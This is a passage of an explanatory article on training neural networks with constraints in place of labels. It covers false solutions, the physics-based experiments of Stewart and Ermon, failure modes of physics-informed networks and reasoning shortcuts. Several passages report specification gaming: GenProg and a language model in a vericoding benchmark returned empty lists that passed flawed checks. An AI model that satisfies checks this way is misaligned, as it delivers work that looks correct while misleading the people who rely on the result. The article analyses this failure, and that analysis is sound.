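# Necessary and sufficient constraints in training neural networks without labels

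## What does it mean to train on constraints, and when is a constraint only necessary?

Constraint-based learning trains a neural network without giving it correct answers to copy. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights until the outputs are good by some measure. Usually the measure is agreement with answers that people have supplied. In constraint-based learning, it is agreement with a rule that every correct answer obeys, such as a law of physics, a logical relation between two outputs, or the requirement that answers to related questions be consistent. The rule is necessary but not sufficient if wrong answers can obey it too. A network can then get a perfect score while computing the wrong thing, and the error can't be detected from the score.

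### From labels to rules

In ordinary supervised training, somebody collects inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and writes the right output $y_i$, the label, beside each one. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output $f(x_i)$ lies from the label. An optimiser then changes the weights in small steps to lower the total:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \big[\, \ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n) \,\big]$$

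Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all functions that the network could compute under some setting of its weights. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, dropped the labels and minimised this instead:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i, f(x_i)) + R(f)$$

The constraint loss $g$ takes an input and the network's output and returns a penalty for breaking the rule, which is zero if the output fully complies. It does not use any label $y_i$. Suppose the input is a short video of a thrown pillow and the output is the pillow's height in each frame. Under gravity the heights form a parabola, so $g$ can find the parabola consistent with gravity that is closest to the network's predictions and add up the differences between the two.

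The second term, the regulariser $R(f)$, expresses a preference among functions before any data are seen, traditionally for simpler ones. *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction* (Ren, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) uses the same objective and also lets $R$ steer training away from degenerate solutions, which is very important when $g$ alone is not enough.

Supervised training is a special case of training on constraints. A label is the strictest possible constraint because it allows only one output for its input. A law of physics allows many outputs for the same video, which is why the method is difficult.

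### Necessary and sufficient

Write $f^*$ for the intended function, the one that people want the network to compute. The solution set contains every function in $\mathcal{F}$ that satisfies the constraint on the data:

$$S = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_i, f(x_i)) = 0 \text{ for every } i \}$$

A constraint is necessary if $f^*$ belongs to $S$. It is sufficient if $S$ contains nothing else, except functions that differ from $f^*$ only in ways that do not matter for its use. This exception is nearly always needed. For example, the parabola rule does not determine which height counts as zero, so a network trained on it can at best recover the heights up to a fixed offset. The offset is harmless if we only want the shape of the throw, but not if we want to know whether the pillow cleared a wall.

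The same two conditions appear in work on judging whether a language model's reply suits a particular user. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained*, require that every acceptable reply meet each constraint (individual necessity) and that the constraints together admit only acceptable replies (joint sufficiency). In training, too, necessity is a property of each rule, while sufficiency is a property of the whole collection, because the solution set of several rules is the overlap of their separate solution sets. Adding a rule can therefore only shrink this set, so it never admits a new false solution but may exclude the right one.

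### A list that is always sorted

Returning a sorted list is necessary for a sorting program to be correct, but not sufficient. Every correct sorting program does it, but so does a program that always returns an empty list, since an empty list has no two items out of order.

This has happened in practice. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of them and keeping those that pass the most tests. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time.

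The missing requirement is that the output contain exactly the input's items, each as often as it occurs in the input. If the counts didn't have to match, 3, 3, 5 could come back as 3, 5. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm as a function whose output is in increasing order and is a permutation of the input. For any list of numbers, exactly one output fits that description, so the two requirements together are sufficient. Sorting programs differ in their steps and speed, but they all compute the same function.

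Such clauses are easy to get slightly wrong. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and had them write programs with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met them. One specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing its duplicates. It required the output to be sorted, and to contain a number exactly when that number is in the input and occurs once in the output. One model's program returned the empty list, and the proof checker correctly accepted it, because with an empty output both sides of that "exactly when" are false for every number. The specification permits any sorted selection from the input without repeats. The intended answer is one of those selections, and someone skimming the specification could easily mistake it for a complete description of the task.

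### Constant, vacuous and equivalent solutions

False solutions come in several forms, and a remedy for one form can leave another untouched.

Always returning the empty list is a constant solution because the output is the same for every input. It satisfies the rule without using the input. Similarly, a network that tracks a moving person under the rule "position changes at a steady speed" can satisfy it by always outputting one fixed position, which is steady motion at speed zero. Training that ends in a constant solution has collapsed. This failure is the easiest to notice because a handful of different inputs will all give the same output.

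A network can satisfy a rule of the form "if P then Q" by never asserting P. This is called vacuous satisfaction, a term from formal verification, the practice of proving properties of programs and circuits. As *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts, Beer and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that a formula can pass a check just because its "if" part never comes true. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. They replaced the labels on all the sixes with the rule that if an image turned upside down reads as a 9, then the image is a 6. Under one earlier training method, the network satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the sixes but recognised 0.0% of them, because it had learned not to read the upside-down images as nines. Its outputs were not constant, since its overall accuracy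 on the ten digits was still 85.5%.

An equivalent false solution is harder to catch. It is a wrong function that depends on the input and scores exactly as well as the right one, usually because it amounts to a relabelling. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe a task in which a network sees pairs of handwritten digits and is trained only on their total. The data contain four sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. A network that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 still gets all four totals right, because the last two sums become 3+2=5 and 3+3=6. Three readings of the digits fit the data, and only one is the intended one. A check for constant or vacuous behaviour would not detect the wrong readings, because the outputs vary with the images and no "if" clause goes unused. All three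 readings also have the same loss, so the loss cannot be used to tell them apart.

### Two different problems

A constraint can also exclude the right answer, rather than let wrong ones through. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models turn programming problems into formal specifications, has examples of both. For a problem about pairs of numbers with no common factor, one model required only that the two numbers not both be even, which wrongly allows 3 and 6. For another problem, a different model wrote a condition so convoluted that correct solutions failed it. The first specification needs an additional rule, while the second needs a looser condition.

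The two problems can occur together in training. People walk at an only roughly constant speed, so their true positions incur a small penalty under a constant-speed rule, while a fixed output incurs none. Judged by the constraint loss alone, the fixed output is therefore better than the true positions.

Overfitting is a separate problem, in which a network matches its training data closely but does badly on new data, typically because it had too little to learn from. It happens even with good labels. Stewart and Ermon trained a comparison network on labels from 11 recordings of walking people, and its correlation with the true positions was 99.8% on its training frames but 80.5% on frames they had held back. More labelled data would be the natural fix.

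More data may not eliminate a false solution. Extra unlabelled inputs remove only the functions that break the rule on those inputs, so a false solution that obeys the rule on every input will remain. The misreading of 2, 3 and 4 would survive a million more images of the same four sums. One new kind of sum, such as 2+2=4, would eliminate it, because the misread version gives 3+3=6. Methodologists in the social sciences make the same distinction between statistical problems, which a larger sample eases, and identification problems, which persist even with an unlimited sample.

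A neighbouring field has a theorem to this effect. In a disentangled representation of data, each coordinate tracks one underlying cause, such as an object's colour or its size. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) restates a result by Locatello and colleagues that, for arbitrary data, no method can find such a representation from unlabelled samples alone, even infinitely many. The true causes and a scrambled version of them generate the same data with the same probabilities, so no method can tell them apart from the data.

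### Why training may find the right answer anyway

Training can succeed even when the solution set is large, because it does not draw from the set at random. Inductive bias is whatever, apart from the data, influences which solution a network reaches. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) examines two sources, architecture and initial weights. The optimiser is another.

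*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of fitting a polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ of very high degree to points on a straight line. Many choices of the coefficients $w_j$ give curves that pass through every point, and most of these curves wiggle wildly in between. Adding a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$ penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. The straight line then has the smallest penalty of all the perfect fits, so the fitting procedure selects it. The polynomial can still represent the wiggly curves, but they have a larger penalty and fit the points no better.

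Often nobody specifies the preference for one solution over another. In linear regression with at least as many features as data points, many solutions can fit the data perfectly, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, provably finds the one with the smallest coefficients overall. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses this as an implicit bias, one that the algorithm's designers did not intend.

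Stewart and Ermon relied on something similar. They wrote that, with luck, wrong functions that satisfy the constraint will be either nonexistent or "too strange to converge to". This worked for the thrown pillow, but for the walking person the network converged to a constant output every time unless they added terms to prevent it. That is roughly what one should expect from a bias towards simplicity, which helps when the false solutions are more complicated than the true one but hurts when they are simpler, as a constant function is.

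### Why accept the risk

People usually train on constraints to avoid the work of labelling. Labelling a thousand videos takes roughly ten times the work of labelling a hundred, whereas people specify a constraint once for a whole dataset, as Ren and colleagues point out. Writing a good constraint takes expertise, though, and some outputs are hard to describe with a formula, such as what a walking skeleton looks like. People who write constraints supply assumptions about the answers instead of the answers themselves. *Position* (2026), on visual learning without labels, argues for stating those assumptions openly, because results that depend on unstated ones may not carry over to other data.

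The other reason is that sometimes nobody can supply reliable labels. The question may be too hard for the labellers, or the answer may be physically out of reach. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts an attempt to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data could take for a solution.

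People who train without labels because labels are expensive can still pay for a few and test the trained network on them, as Stewart and Ermon did. If reliable labels do not exist, that test is impossible, and a false solution may go unnoticed unless it looks absurd, as it did with the rocks.

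## How far can a law of physics replace labels?

A law of physics can replace labels only as far as it excludes wrong outputs. Stewart and Ermon trained one network on the law for a falling object and another on the rule that a walking person moves at a steady speed. The falling-object law was almost enough by itself, but the steady-speed rule was not. Simple algebra shows why, and also shows that some wrong outputs are penalised by neither loss.

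### The thrown pillow

The data came from 65 throws of a pillow across the view of a fixed laptop webcam, 602 images in all at 10 frames per second. A small network with random starting weights received one image at a time and output one number, which was supposed to be the pillow's height. Training took runs of five consecutive frames and tested the five outputs together against this equation:

$$y_i = y_0 + v_0 (i\Delta t) + a (i\Delta t)^2$$

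Here $\Delta t$ is 0.1 seconds and $a$ is −9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. The starting height $y_0$ and starting speed $v_0$ differ between throws and are unknown. For any five outputs $f_1, \dots, f_5$, the procedure chooses the $y_0$ and $v_0$ that bring the parabola as close as possible to them. Changing $y_0$ and $v_0$ can shift and tilt the parabola but can't change its curvature. The constraint loss is the sum of the remaining gaps, $\sum_i |\hat y_i - f_i|$, where $\hat y_i$ are the heights on the chosen parabola.

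The textbook formula has $\tfrac12 a$ where the printed equation has $a$. Without the factor of $\tfrac12$, the parabola bends twice as sharply as the path of a real throw, so a network that fits it perfectly outputs twice the height in metres. This only rescales the output, and the evaluation used correlation, which ignores scale.

On held-out images, the label-free network's outputs had a 90.1% correlation with heights the researchers had marked by hand. A network trained on labels reached 94.5%, and uniformly random outputs would be expected to score 12.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the labelled network because its labels and the test heights were both in pixels. Gravity is constant in metres, so the label-free network had to correct for the pillow's distance from the camera, and some of the 4.4-point gap may come from making that correction properly.

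### The walking man

The second dataset had 507 images from 11 recordings of people walking in six scenes. When a person walks at constant speed, five positions taken at equal time intervals lie on a straight line when plotted against time. The natural constraint loss is therefore the same as the pillow's, but without gravity. It fits the best straight line to the five outputs and adds up the deviations. Training with this loss alone always collapsed.

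To compare the two cases, write $r(f)$ for what remains of five outputs $f$ after subtracting their best-fitting straight line. A straight line can absorb any constant, so multiplying the outputs by $\lambda$ and adding $C$ gives

$$r(\lambda f + C) = \lambda\, r(f)$$

For the walker, the loss is the total size of $r(f)$. Halving the outputs halves the loss, and setting $\lambda = 0$ makes the output constant and the loss zero. Since the correct positions have a small positive loss, shrinking them always lowers the loss.

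For the pillow, the loss is the total size of $r(f) - r(q)$, where $q$ is the list of gravity terms $a(i\Delta t)^2$. Correct heights have $r(f) = r(q)$, so their loss is zero. Multiplying correct heights by $\lambda$ leaves a difference of $(\lambda - 1)\, r(q)$, which is zero only if $\lambda = 1$. A constant output gives a loss of 0.78 for every five frames. Gravity thus fixes the scale and sign of the output, because its acceleration is known, non-zero and in effect already measured for every throw.

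Stewart and Ermon dealt with the walker by adding two terms to the loss. The first subtracts 0.6 times the standard deviation of the five outputs, which rewards spread. On its own, this term would make the loss fall without limit as the outputs grew. The second adds 0.8 times the sum of the largest excursion above 10 and the largest below 0. Leaving the range from 0 to 10 adds more to the loss than the extra spread subtracts, so the best outputs are as spread out as the range allows.

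The spread term prevents collapse only if people walk steadily enough. If the correct positions have total deviation $d$ from a straight line and standard deviation $s$, then scaling them by a positive $\lambda$ gives a loss of $\lambda(d - 0.6s)$, as long as they stay in range. This loss falls as $\lambda$ grows only if $d < 0.6s$. For five nearly evenly spaced positions, the deviations must add up to less than about 0.85 of the distance walked between consecutive frames. A person who turns round halfway through the five frames would break this condition, and a constant output would again have the lower loss for those frames.

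When trained with both terms on the first half of each recording, the network achieved a 95.4% correlation on the second half. The network trained on labels overfitted and achieved 80.5%, but Stewart and Ermon expected a well-trained one to be nearly perfect.

### Wrong outputs with the same loss

Both losses still allow false solutions that depend on the image. The examples below follow from the equations and are not findings of the paper.

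In free fall, ignoring air resistance, a pillow's horizontal position $x$ changes at a constant speed. Suppose the network outputs $y + kx$, the height plus some multiple of the horizontal position, which amounts to measuring height along a tilted axis. The added term is linear in time, so the fit absorbs it and the residual is zero for every $k$. Since the loss does not depend on $k$, whatever tilt the starting weights produce may survive training. A correlation of 90.1% rules out a large $k$ but not a moderate one. If $x$ and $y$ varied independently and by the same amount, $y + 0.48x$ would have exactly that correlation with $y$.

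For the walker, the mirrored output $10 - f$ has the same loss as $f$, because it lies just as close to a straight line, has the same spread and stays between 0 and 10. The network might also mirror its output in only some scenes. It might do so according to which way the person faces, so that the output measures progress along the walk rather than position.

The 95.4% result doesn't rule out any of these possibilities. The outputs were in arbitrary units, so the researchers fitted the best scale and offset for each recording before measuring the correlation, and a fitted scale can be negative. They noted that the scale and offset could differ between scenes, so the test did not demonstrate a complete solution to locating the person. Correlation is also a lenient measure for such smooth movement. For positions spread evenly from 0 to 10, the square of the position has a 96.8% correlation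 with the position.

Mirrored solutions occur in practice. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Physics-constrained indirect supervised learning*, predicted the compressive strength of rock along boreholes from routine measurements such as density and resistivity. They had no strength labels for training, but they had recordings of how fast sound travels through the rock, which known formulas convert into stiffness. Strength is a linear function of stiffness, so their loss measured how far the outputs were from the nearest linear function of stiffness. In 50 independent runs, the network found the correct curve 25 times and an upside-down version 25 times. Its outputs also tended to shrink towards zero during training, until the loss became too small to guide further progress.

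Chen and Zhang stopped the shrinkage by normalising the fitted values at every step. Physics determines whether strength rises or falls with the sound measurements, so they chose between the two curves by checking which one moved in the right direction. Part of their difficulty came from the loss, not the physics. Their formulas together make strength equal to about 1.70 times the stiffness minus 2.03, but the loss allows any multiple and offset, including a multiple of zero.

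A little information is often enough to remove such ambiguities. If the network applies one tilt and one offset to all the throws, two labelled frames with the pillow at different horizontal positions would determine both. The walker would need two labelled positions per scene if the scale and offset differ between scenes. Similarly, a differential equation has a family of solutions, and a few known values select one of them.

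### Differential equations and starting values

A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rate of change. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained to represent the solution of such an equation. It takes a time, and usually a place, as input and outputs the quantity at that point, such as temperature or pressure. Training penalises the residual, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation, at a set of sampled points.

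The simplest useful example is $u' = -u$, which describes something that decays at a rate proportional to how much is left. Every function $u(t) = c\,e^{-t}$ satisfies it, whatever the number $c$, and $c = 0$ gives the function that is zero at all times. A network trained on the equation alone could settle on any of them with a perfect score. Requiring $u(0) = 1$ leaves only $c = 1$. The usual loss includes both requirements:

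$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(u'(t_i) + u(t_i)\big)^2 + \big(u(0) - 1\big)^2$$

The starting value works as a single label. An equation in space and time needs a starting value at every place (the initial condition) and usually some requirement at the edges of the region (a boundary condition). The equation is a necessary constraint, and it is sufficient when combined with these conditions. Networks trained on the equation and its conditions still sometimes end up close to the zero solution.

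### Missing the only solution

The standard example is the convection equation, which describes a pattern carried along at speed $\beta$:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0, \qquad u(x, 0) = \sin x$$

The pattern is defined on a loop of length $2\pi$, so the values at the two ends must match. The only solution is $\sin(x - \beta t)$, which is the starting wave moving without changing shape. The zero function satisfies the equation and the boundary condition, and only the initial condition excludes it.

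*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) found that a PINN solved this problem for small $\beta$ but had a relative error of almost 100% for $\beta$ above 10. An output of zero everywhere would have an error of 100%. The network was large enough to represent the right answer. *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (Daw, Bu and colleagues, 2022) found that at $\beta = 50$ the equation loss fell steadily while the error stayed flat. After 300,000 iterations, the average error over five runs was 108.7%.

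A calculation of the loss suggests why speed matters so much. Suppose that early in training the network has learned the starting wave but not its motion, and outputs $\sin x$ at all times. Its mean squared residual is $\beta^2/2$, which is 0.5 for $\beta = 1$ but 1,250 for $\beta = 50$. An output of zero has no residual and misses the initial condition by a mean square of only 0.5. Until the network finds the moving wave, flattening the output therefore greatly reduces the loss at $\beta = 50$ with the usual equal weights. That wave goes through about eight cycles at each place between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, and networks tend to learn rapid oscillations late.

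Daw and colleagues explain the failure as one of propagation. Training supplies correct values only at the initial time and the boundary, and these have to spread inwards. If interior points reach a trivial solution first, they pull their neighbours towards it, and a narrow band with a very large residual forms between the correct and trivial regions. *Curriculum Learning of Physics-Informed Neural Networks based on Spatial Correlation* (2026) reports that Penwarden and colleagues classify this collapse to near zero as one of three such failures. In another, information from the boundary never reaches the interior. In the third, something blocks it on the way, and parts of the interior take a wrong form.

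The solution is unique if the equation holds at every point, but training checks only finitely many. Suppose we sample $u' = -u$ at $t = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3$ and so on. A function that starts at 1, drops to zero before $t = 0.1$ and stays there has zero loss, even though it is wrong almost everywhere.

*On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for the Allen–Cahn equation, which models how the components of an alloy separate. A function that stays at 0 in the middle of the region and at −1 on both sides has zero equation loss with probability one, because randomly chosen points almost never land on the jumps. A network's output is continuous, so it can only approximate these jumps with very steep transitions.

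Zero is an example of a fixed point, a state in which a system stays if it starts there. A pendulum has two, hanging straight down and balanced upright. Rohrhofer and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of many pendulum settings and counted a run as successful if its relative error was below 15%. With four layers of 50 units and tanh activations, 98 of 100 networks correctly simulated 2.5 seconds of swinging from 25 degrees. At 5 seconds, none of the 100 succeeded, and all their solutions were drawn towards the hanging position. Networks with eight layers of 100 units all succeeded at 5 seconds, but only 49 of 100 did at 7.5 seconds. When the pendulum was released at 175 degrees, almost upright, no design they tried succeeded more than once in 100 runs at 7.5 seconds.

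They also found cases in which the wrong solution had the lower loss. One was $y' = y(1 - y^2)$, started slightly above the fixed point at 0, where the true solution moves away from 0 and approaches 1. They built the starting value into the network, which left the true solution as the only function with zero loss. But no real network reaches exactly zero, and an output that stays near its starting value $y_0$ has a residual of roughly $y_0$, so its squared loss is only about $y_0^2$. As a control, they guided some networks with ten correct values for the first half of training and then used the physics loss alone. These networks learned the true solution, but for small enough $y_0$ they still ended with a higher loss than the unguided networks that had learned the wrong one, so a better optimiser would make this problem worse.

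The same thing happened with fluid flowing past a round obstacle, where the real flow sheds vortices regularly. A network that received data for only half of the first shedding cycle drifted into a steady flow without vortices. Its lowest physics loss was 0.000083, compared with 0.00021 for a network that received data throughout and reproduced the vortices. The second network also had to fit the data, which may have raised its physics loss somewhat.

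Building in the boundary conditions doesn't guarantee success either. In *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025), a PINN built this way converged to a trivial output, even though the equation had a driving force and zero was therefore not a solution. It had reached a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

### Disputed causes and remedies

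The early remedies made the problem easier and then gradually restored its difficulty. Krishnapriyan and colleagues either started training with a small $\beta$ and raised it, or had the network solve one short stretch of time after another. Both reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 100 in their tests. Rohrhofer and colleagues later gave a plausible reason why short stretches help. When they plotted the loss for shorter simulations, the false minimum near the fixed point became shallower and then disappeared. Daw and colleagues instead changed how points are sampled. At each iteration, their method keeps the points whose residual is above average and replaces the others with new random ones, so points accumulate where the network's solution doesn't satisfy the equation.

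Papers from 2025 and 2026 give different explanations of the underlying cause. In *ProPINN*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) blame the architecture. An ordinary PINN processes each point separately. They show that a training step that corrects the output at one point may hardly change the output at the next, so correct values spread poorly. Their network processes each point together with random nearby points.

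Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, attribute these failures to rounding. PINNs commonly run in single precision, which can't register relative changes below about 0.00000012. The optimiser stops when changes fall below 0.0000001, so it can end training too early. In single precision, training on the convection equation failed from all 2,000 of their random starting points. They also took a network that had stopped in the failed state, switched it to double precision and continued training. The error dropped steeply and the loss fell further without first rising, so the optimiser had not been trapped in a separate valley of the loss.

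Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that precision is neither necessary nor sufficient. In double precision, a PINN that solves the wave equation with 10,201 sampled points fails with 144. The residual of failed networks dipped exactly at the sampled points and was large between them. They fix this by adding a penalty on how steeply the residual changes around each point, which makes it hard for the network to satisfy the equation only at the sampled points. An ordinary penalty on large weights also removed the failure, though less efficiently.

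For the convection equation with $\beta = 50$, the average relative errors were:

| Work | Remedy | Plain network | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | Keep points with large residuals | 108.7% | 1.98% |
| Ma and colleagues | Process neighbouring points together | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Double precision | 76.4% | 0.72% |
| Andersen and Matsubara | Penalty on residual slope, double precision | not given | 0.00054% |

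The last result used 800 sampled points, against 10,403 for the one above it.

These explanations are more compatible than they seem from the titles. On the dense grid that Xu and colleagues used, the failed network had a loss of 0.0133 and the successful one a loss of 0.000005, so the loss did distinguish the right solution from the wrong one, and the optimiser stopped too early. With few points, a network may fit only those points. But Andersen and Matsubara probably go too far in calling the failed state a global minimum, because the failed convection run they describe had a training loss of around 0.1, while their regularised network reached a loss below one billionth with the same number of points.

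Higher precision and a better optimiser are not always enough. Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, simulated high-frequency sound in molten metal around a vibrating probe. A solution of zero everywhere satisfies their equation and every boundary condition except the one at the probe. They also supplied 136 values from a conventional simulation as labels. Judged by the median of five runs, five established architectures failed even with double precision and a stronger optimiser. A shallow network built from adjustable polynomials succeeded, with errors on the order of 1%. For the higher vibrations of a beam, the same shallow design worked only with both double precision and the stronger optimiser.

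Other recent remedies act at the beginning of training. *LIGO-PINN* (Anurag, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) learns starting weights from which a PINN is less likely to fail. *Stabilizing PINNs* (2025) adds a penalty that keeps early training away from outputs that don't change over time, much like the spread term for the walking man. The penalty raised success rates substantially, although many of the remaining failures involved saddle points.

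Unlike the mirrored walker, most of these false solutions break the law somewhere. Andersen and Matsubara detected failures without labels by computing the loss at 10,000 fresh random points, where it was much higher than at the training points. The same check would not detect a mirrored walker or a tilted height, because both obey the constraint on every new video.

Testing a PINN on fresh points can still miss errors, because the network can reduce one part of the physics loss while increasing another. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (Musah, 2026) compared pairs of solvers that output both a quantity and its gradient. One solver in each pair computed the gradient from the quantity. The other output it separately, with a small penalty in the loss (weight 0.001) for any mismatch between the two. In 53 of 64 pairs, the second solver had the lower equation residual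 on held-out points but a gradient that did not match its own quantity. This is not very surprising with such a small weight, but anyone choosing by the equation residual would have picked the wrong solver in those pairs.

Musah also added a term that nudged a simulated flow towards four vortices at chosen places. The total swirl in the solver's output was 0.601, and it was still 0.569 without the force that was supposed to drive the flow. Both versions passed every physics check.

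## How can a wrong answer obey a logical rule as well as the right one?

A rule of the form "if A then B" forbids only one of the four combinations of two yes-or-no outputs, A without B. A network can assign the other three to the wrong images without breaking the rule. Stewart and Ermon met this problem in their third experiment, which used a logical rule instead of the law of motion.

### Peach and Mario

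The images measured 56 by 56 pixels and contained up to four video-game characters (Peach, Mario, Yoshi and Bowser), whose appearance varied slightly through rotation and reflection. Yoshi and Bowser appeared at random. Mario appeared in every image that contained Peach, and sometimes without her. One network had to output $y_1 = 1$ if Peach was present and $y_1 = 0$ if not, and a second network had to output $y_2$ in the same way for Mario. The only supervision was the rule $y_1 \Rightarrow y_2$.

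In the preprint, the first term of the loss equals 1 when the rule holds, so minimising it would encourage violations. We have to read it instead as a penalty for the output (1, 0).

Both networks can avoid that penalty without using the image. The rule always holds if both always output 1, or if the Peach network always outputs 0, whatever the Mario network does. Stewart and Ermon therefore added three terms, computed on batches of 16 images.

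The first term penalises any difference between a network's output for an image and its output for a mirrored copy. Without this term, the networks could satisfy the rule using position alone. For example, the first network could output 1 when a character is in the top left corner, and the second could output 1 when a character is anywhere in the left half. A 1 from the first network would then always imply a 1 from the second, but neither output would depend on who the character was.

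The second term rewards spread, as it did for the walking man. For each network, it subtracts the standard deviation, across the batch, of the probability assigned to the answer 1.

The third term is meant to make the three allowed pairs of outputs equally common. For each allowed pair $v$, the printed formula is

$$h_3(v) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \Big(\Pr[f(x_i)=v] - \tfrac13 + \big(\tfrac13 - \mu_v\big)\Big)^2$$

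where $\mu_v$ is the share of images in the batch for which $v$ is the most probable pair. As printed, the $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac13$ cancel, and a confident constant output has no penalty at all. The plus sign before the inner bracket is probably a misprint for a minus. With a minus, each pair has a target probability of one third, which goes down if the pair is already too common in the batch and up if it is too rare. Summed over the three pairs, the penalty is then 2.67 for a confident constant output and 0.67 for confident outputs divided equally among the pairs.

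The weights of the three terms were 0.65, 0.65 and 0.95. After 4,000 training steps, the networks correctly described all 128 test images. When Stewart and Ermon removed any one of the terms, training failed.

They don't describe those failures, but the arithmetic suggests likely reasons for two of them. Without the balance term, the spread is greatest when each network outputs 1 on half of the images. The networks can do this without breaking the rule if they always give the same output as each other. Their two standard deviations then add up to 1.00, compared with 0.94 when the three pairs are equally common. Without the spread term, the balance penalty is lowest when the networks are unsure about every image and tiny differences decide which pair is the most probable.

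### A false solution with the same score

Stewart and Ermon pointed out that a wrong solution can still do as well as the right one after all three additions. Their example keeps the Peach network's output and inverts the Mario network's output whenever Peach is absent:

$$\hat y_1 = y_1, \qquad \hat y_2 = \begin{cases} y_2 & \text{if } y_1 = 1 \\ 1 - y_2 & \text{if } y_1 = 0 \end{cases}$$

The second network now outputs 1 if both characters are present or if neither is. Suppose there are 300 images, 100 of each possible kind:

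| Image contains | Number of images | Right output | False output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach and Mario | 100 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Mario only | 100 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Neither | 100 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The Mario network is wrong on 200 of the 300 images, but the forbidden pair (1, 0) never occurs, and each allowed pair still occurs 100 times. The first network still outputs 1 on 100 images and the second on 200, so the spread is the same. Mirroring an image doesn't change which characters it contains, so the reflection term stays at zero, and every part of the loss is the same for both solutions.

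### Six relabellings, five of them false

This example is one of several. The count that follows is a derivation from the loss and does not appear in the paper.

Each of the three kinds of image can receive any of the three allowed pairs, which gives 27 possible assignments. All 27 obey the rule. Three of them are constant and 18 use only two of the pairs, so the balance term penalises these 21. The other six use every pair once. If the three kinds of image are equally common, all six have the same expected loss, and only one is right:

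| Both present | Mario only | Neither | First network outputs 1 for | Second network outputs 1 for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Peach present (right) | Mario present (right) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | Peach present | Both or neither present |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Mario without Peach | Mario present |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Mario absent | Both or neither present |
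| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Mario without Peach | Peach absent |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Mario absent | Peach absent |

The last row shows the contrapositive swap. "If Peach is present, Mario is present" is logically equivalent to "if Mario is absent, Peach is absent". The first network can therefore detect Mario's absence and the second Peach's absence, and their outputs still satisfy the rule even though each network is wrong on two thirds of the images.

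The six solutions are those that depend only on Peach and Mario. The networks could also use one relabelling for images with Yoshi and another for images without him, just as the walking man's position could be mirrored in some scenes but not others. That gives 36 combinations, or 1,296 if the relabelling also depends on Bowser. If Yoshi and Bowser appear independently of the other two, all of these combinations have the same expected loss.

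Researchers who combine neural networks with logic use the term "reasoning shortcut" for learned concepts that satisfy the rules but have the wrong meaning. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), these shortcuts can occur even when the rules are accurate and complete and the data contain no errors. For example, the Peach and Mario rule allows a shortcut even though it is true of every image.

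### Reading a single region

Stewart and Ermon addressed this by limiting how much of the image each network could use. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, reduce it to a 7 × 7 grid with 64 numbers at each location. The Peach network finds the location whose 64 numbers have the highest average and predicts from those numbers alone. The Mario network works the same way, except that if the Peach network outputs 1, the Mario network can't use any location within two cells of the one the Peach network used. This blocks up to 25 of the 49 locations and prevents the networks from satisfying the rule trivially by both detecting the same character, such as Yoshi.

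The remedy assumes that a small region is enough to identify one character but not to compare two. A network needs information about both characters to output 1 for "both or neither present" or for "Mario without Peach". Four of the five false solutions require at least one such output, so the remedy appears to exclude those four.

A closer look suggests it strictly excludes only two of them, because the choice of region also carries information. Suppose a network's numbers are highest at Peach, next highest at Mario and lower everywhere else. If the chosen region contains Mario, Peach must be absent, since otherwise the network would have chosen her region. The network can therefore detect "Mario without Peach" from one region. By inverting that output, it can also detect "both or neither present".

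The blocked zone defeats this trick in two cases:

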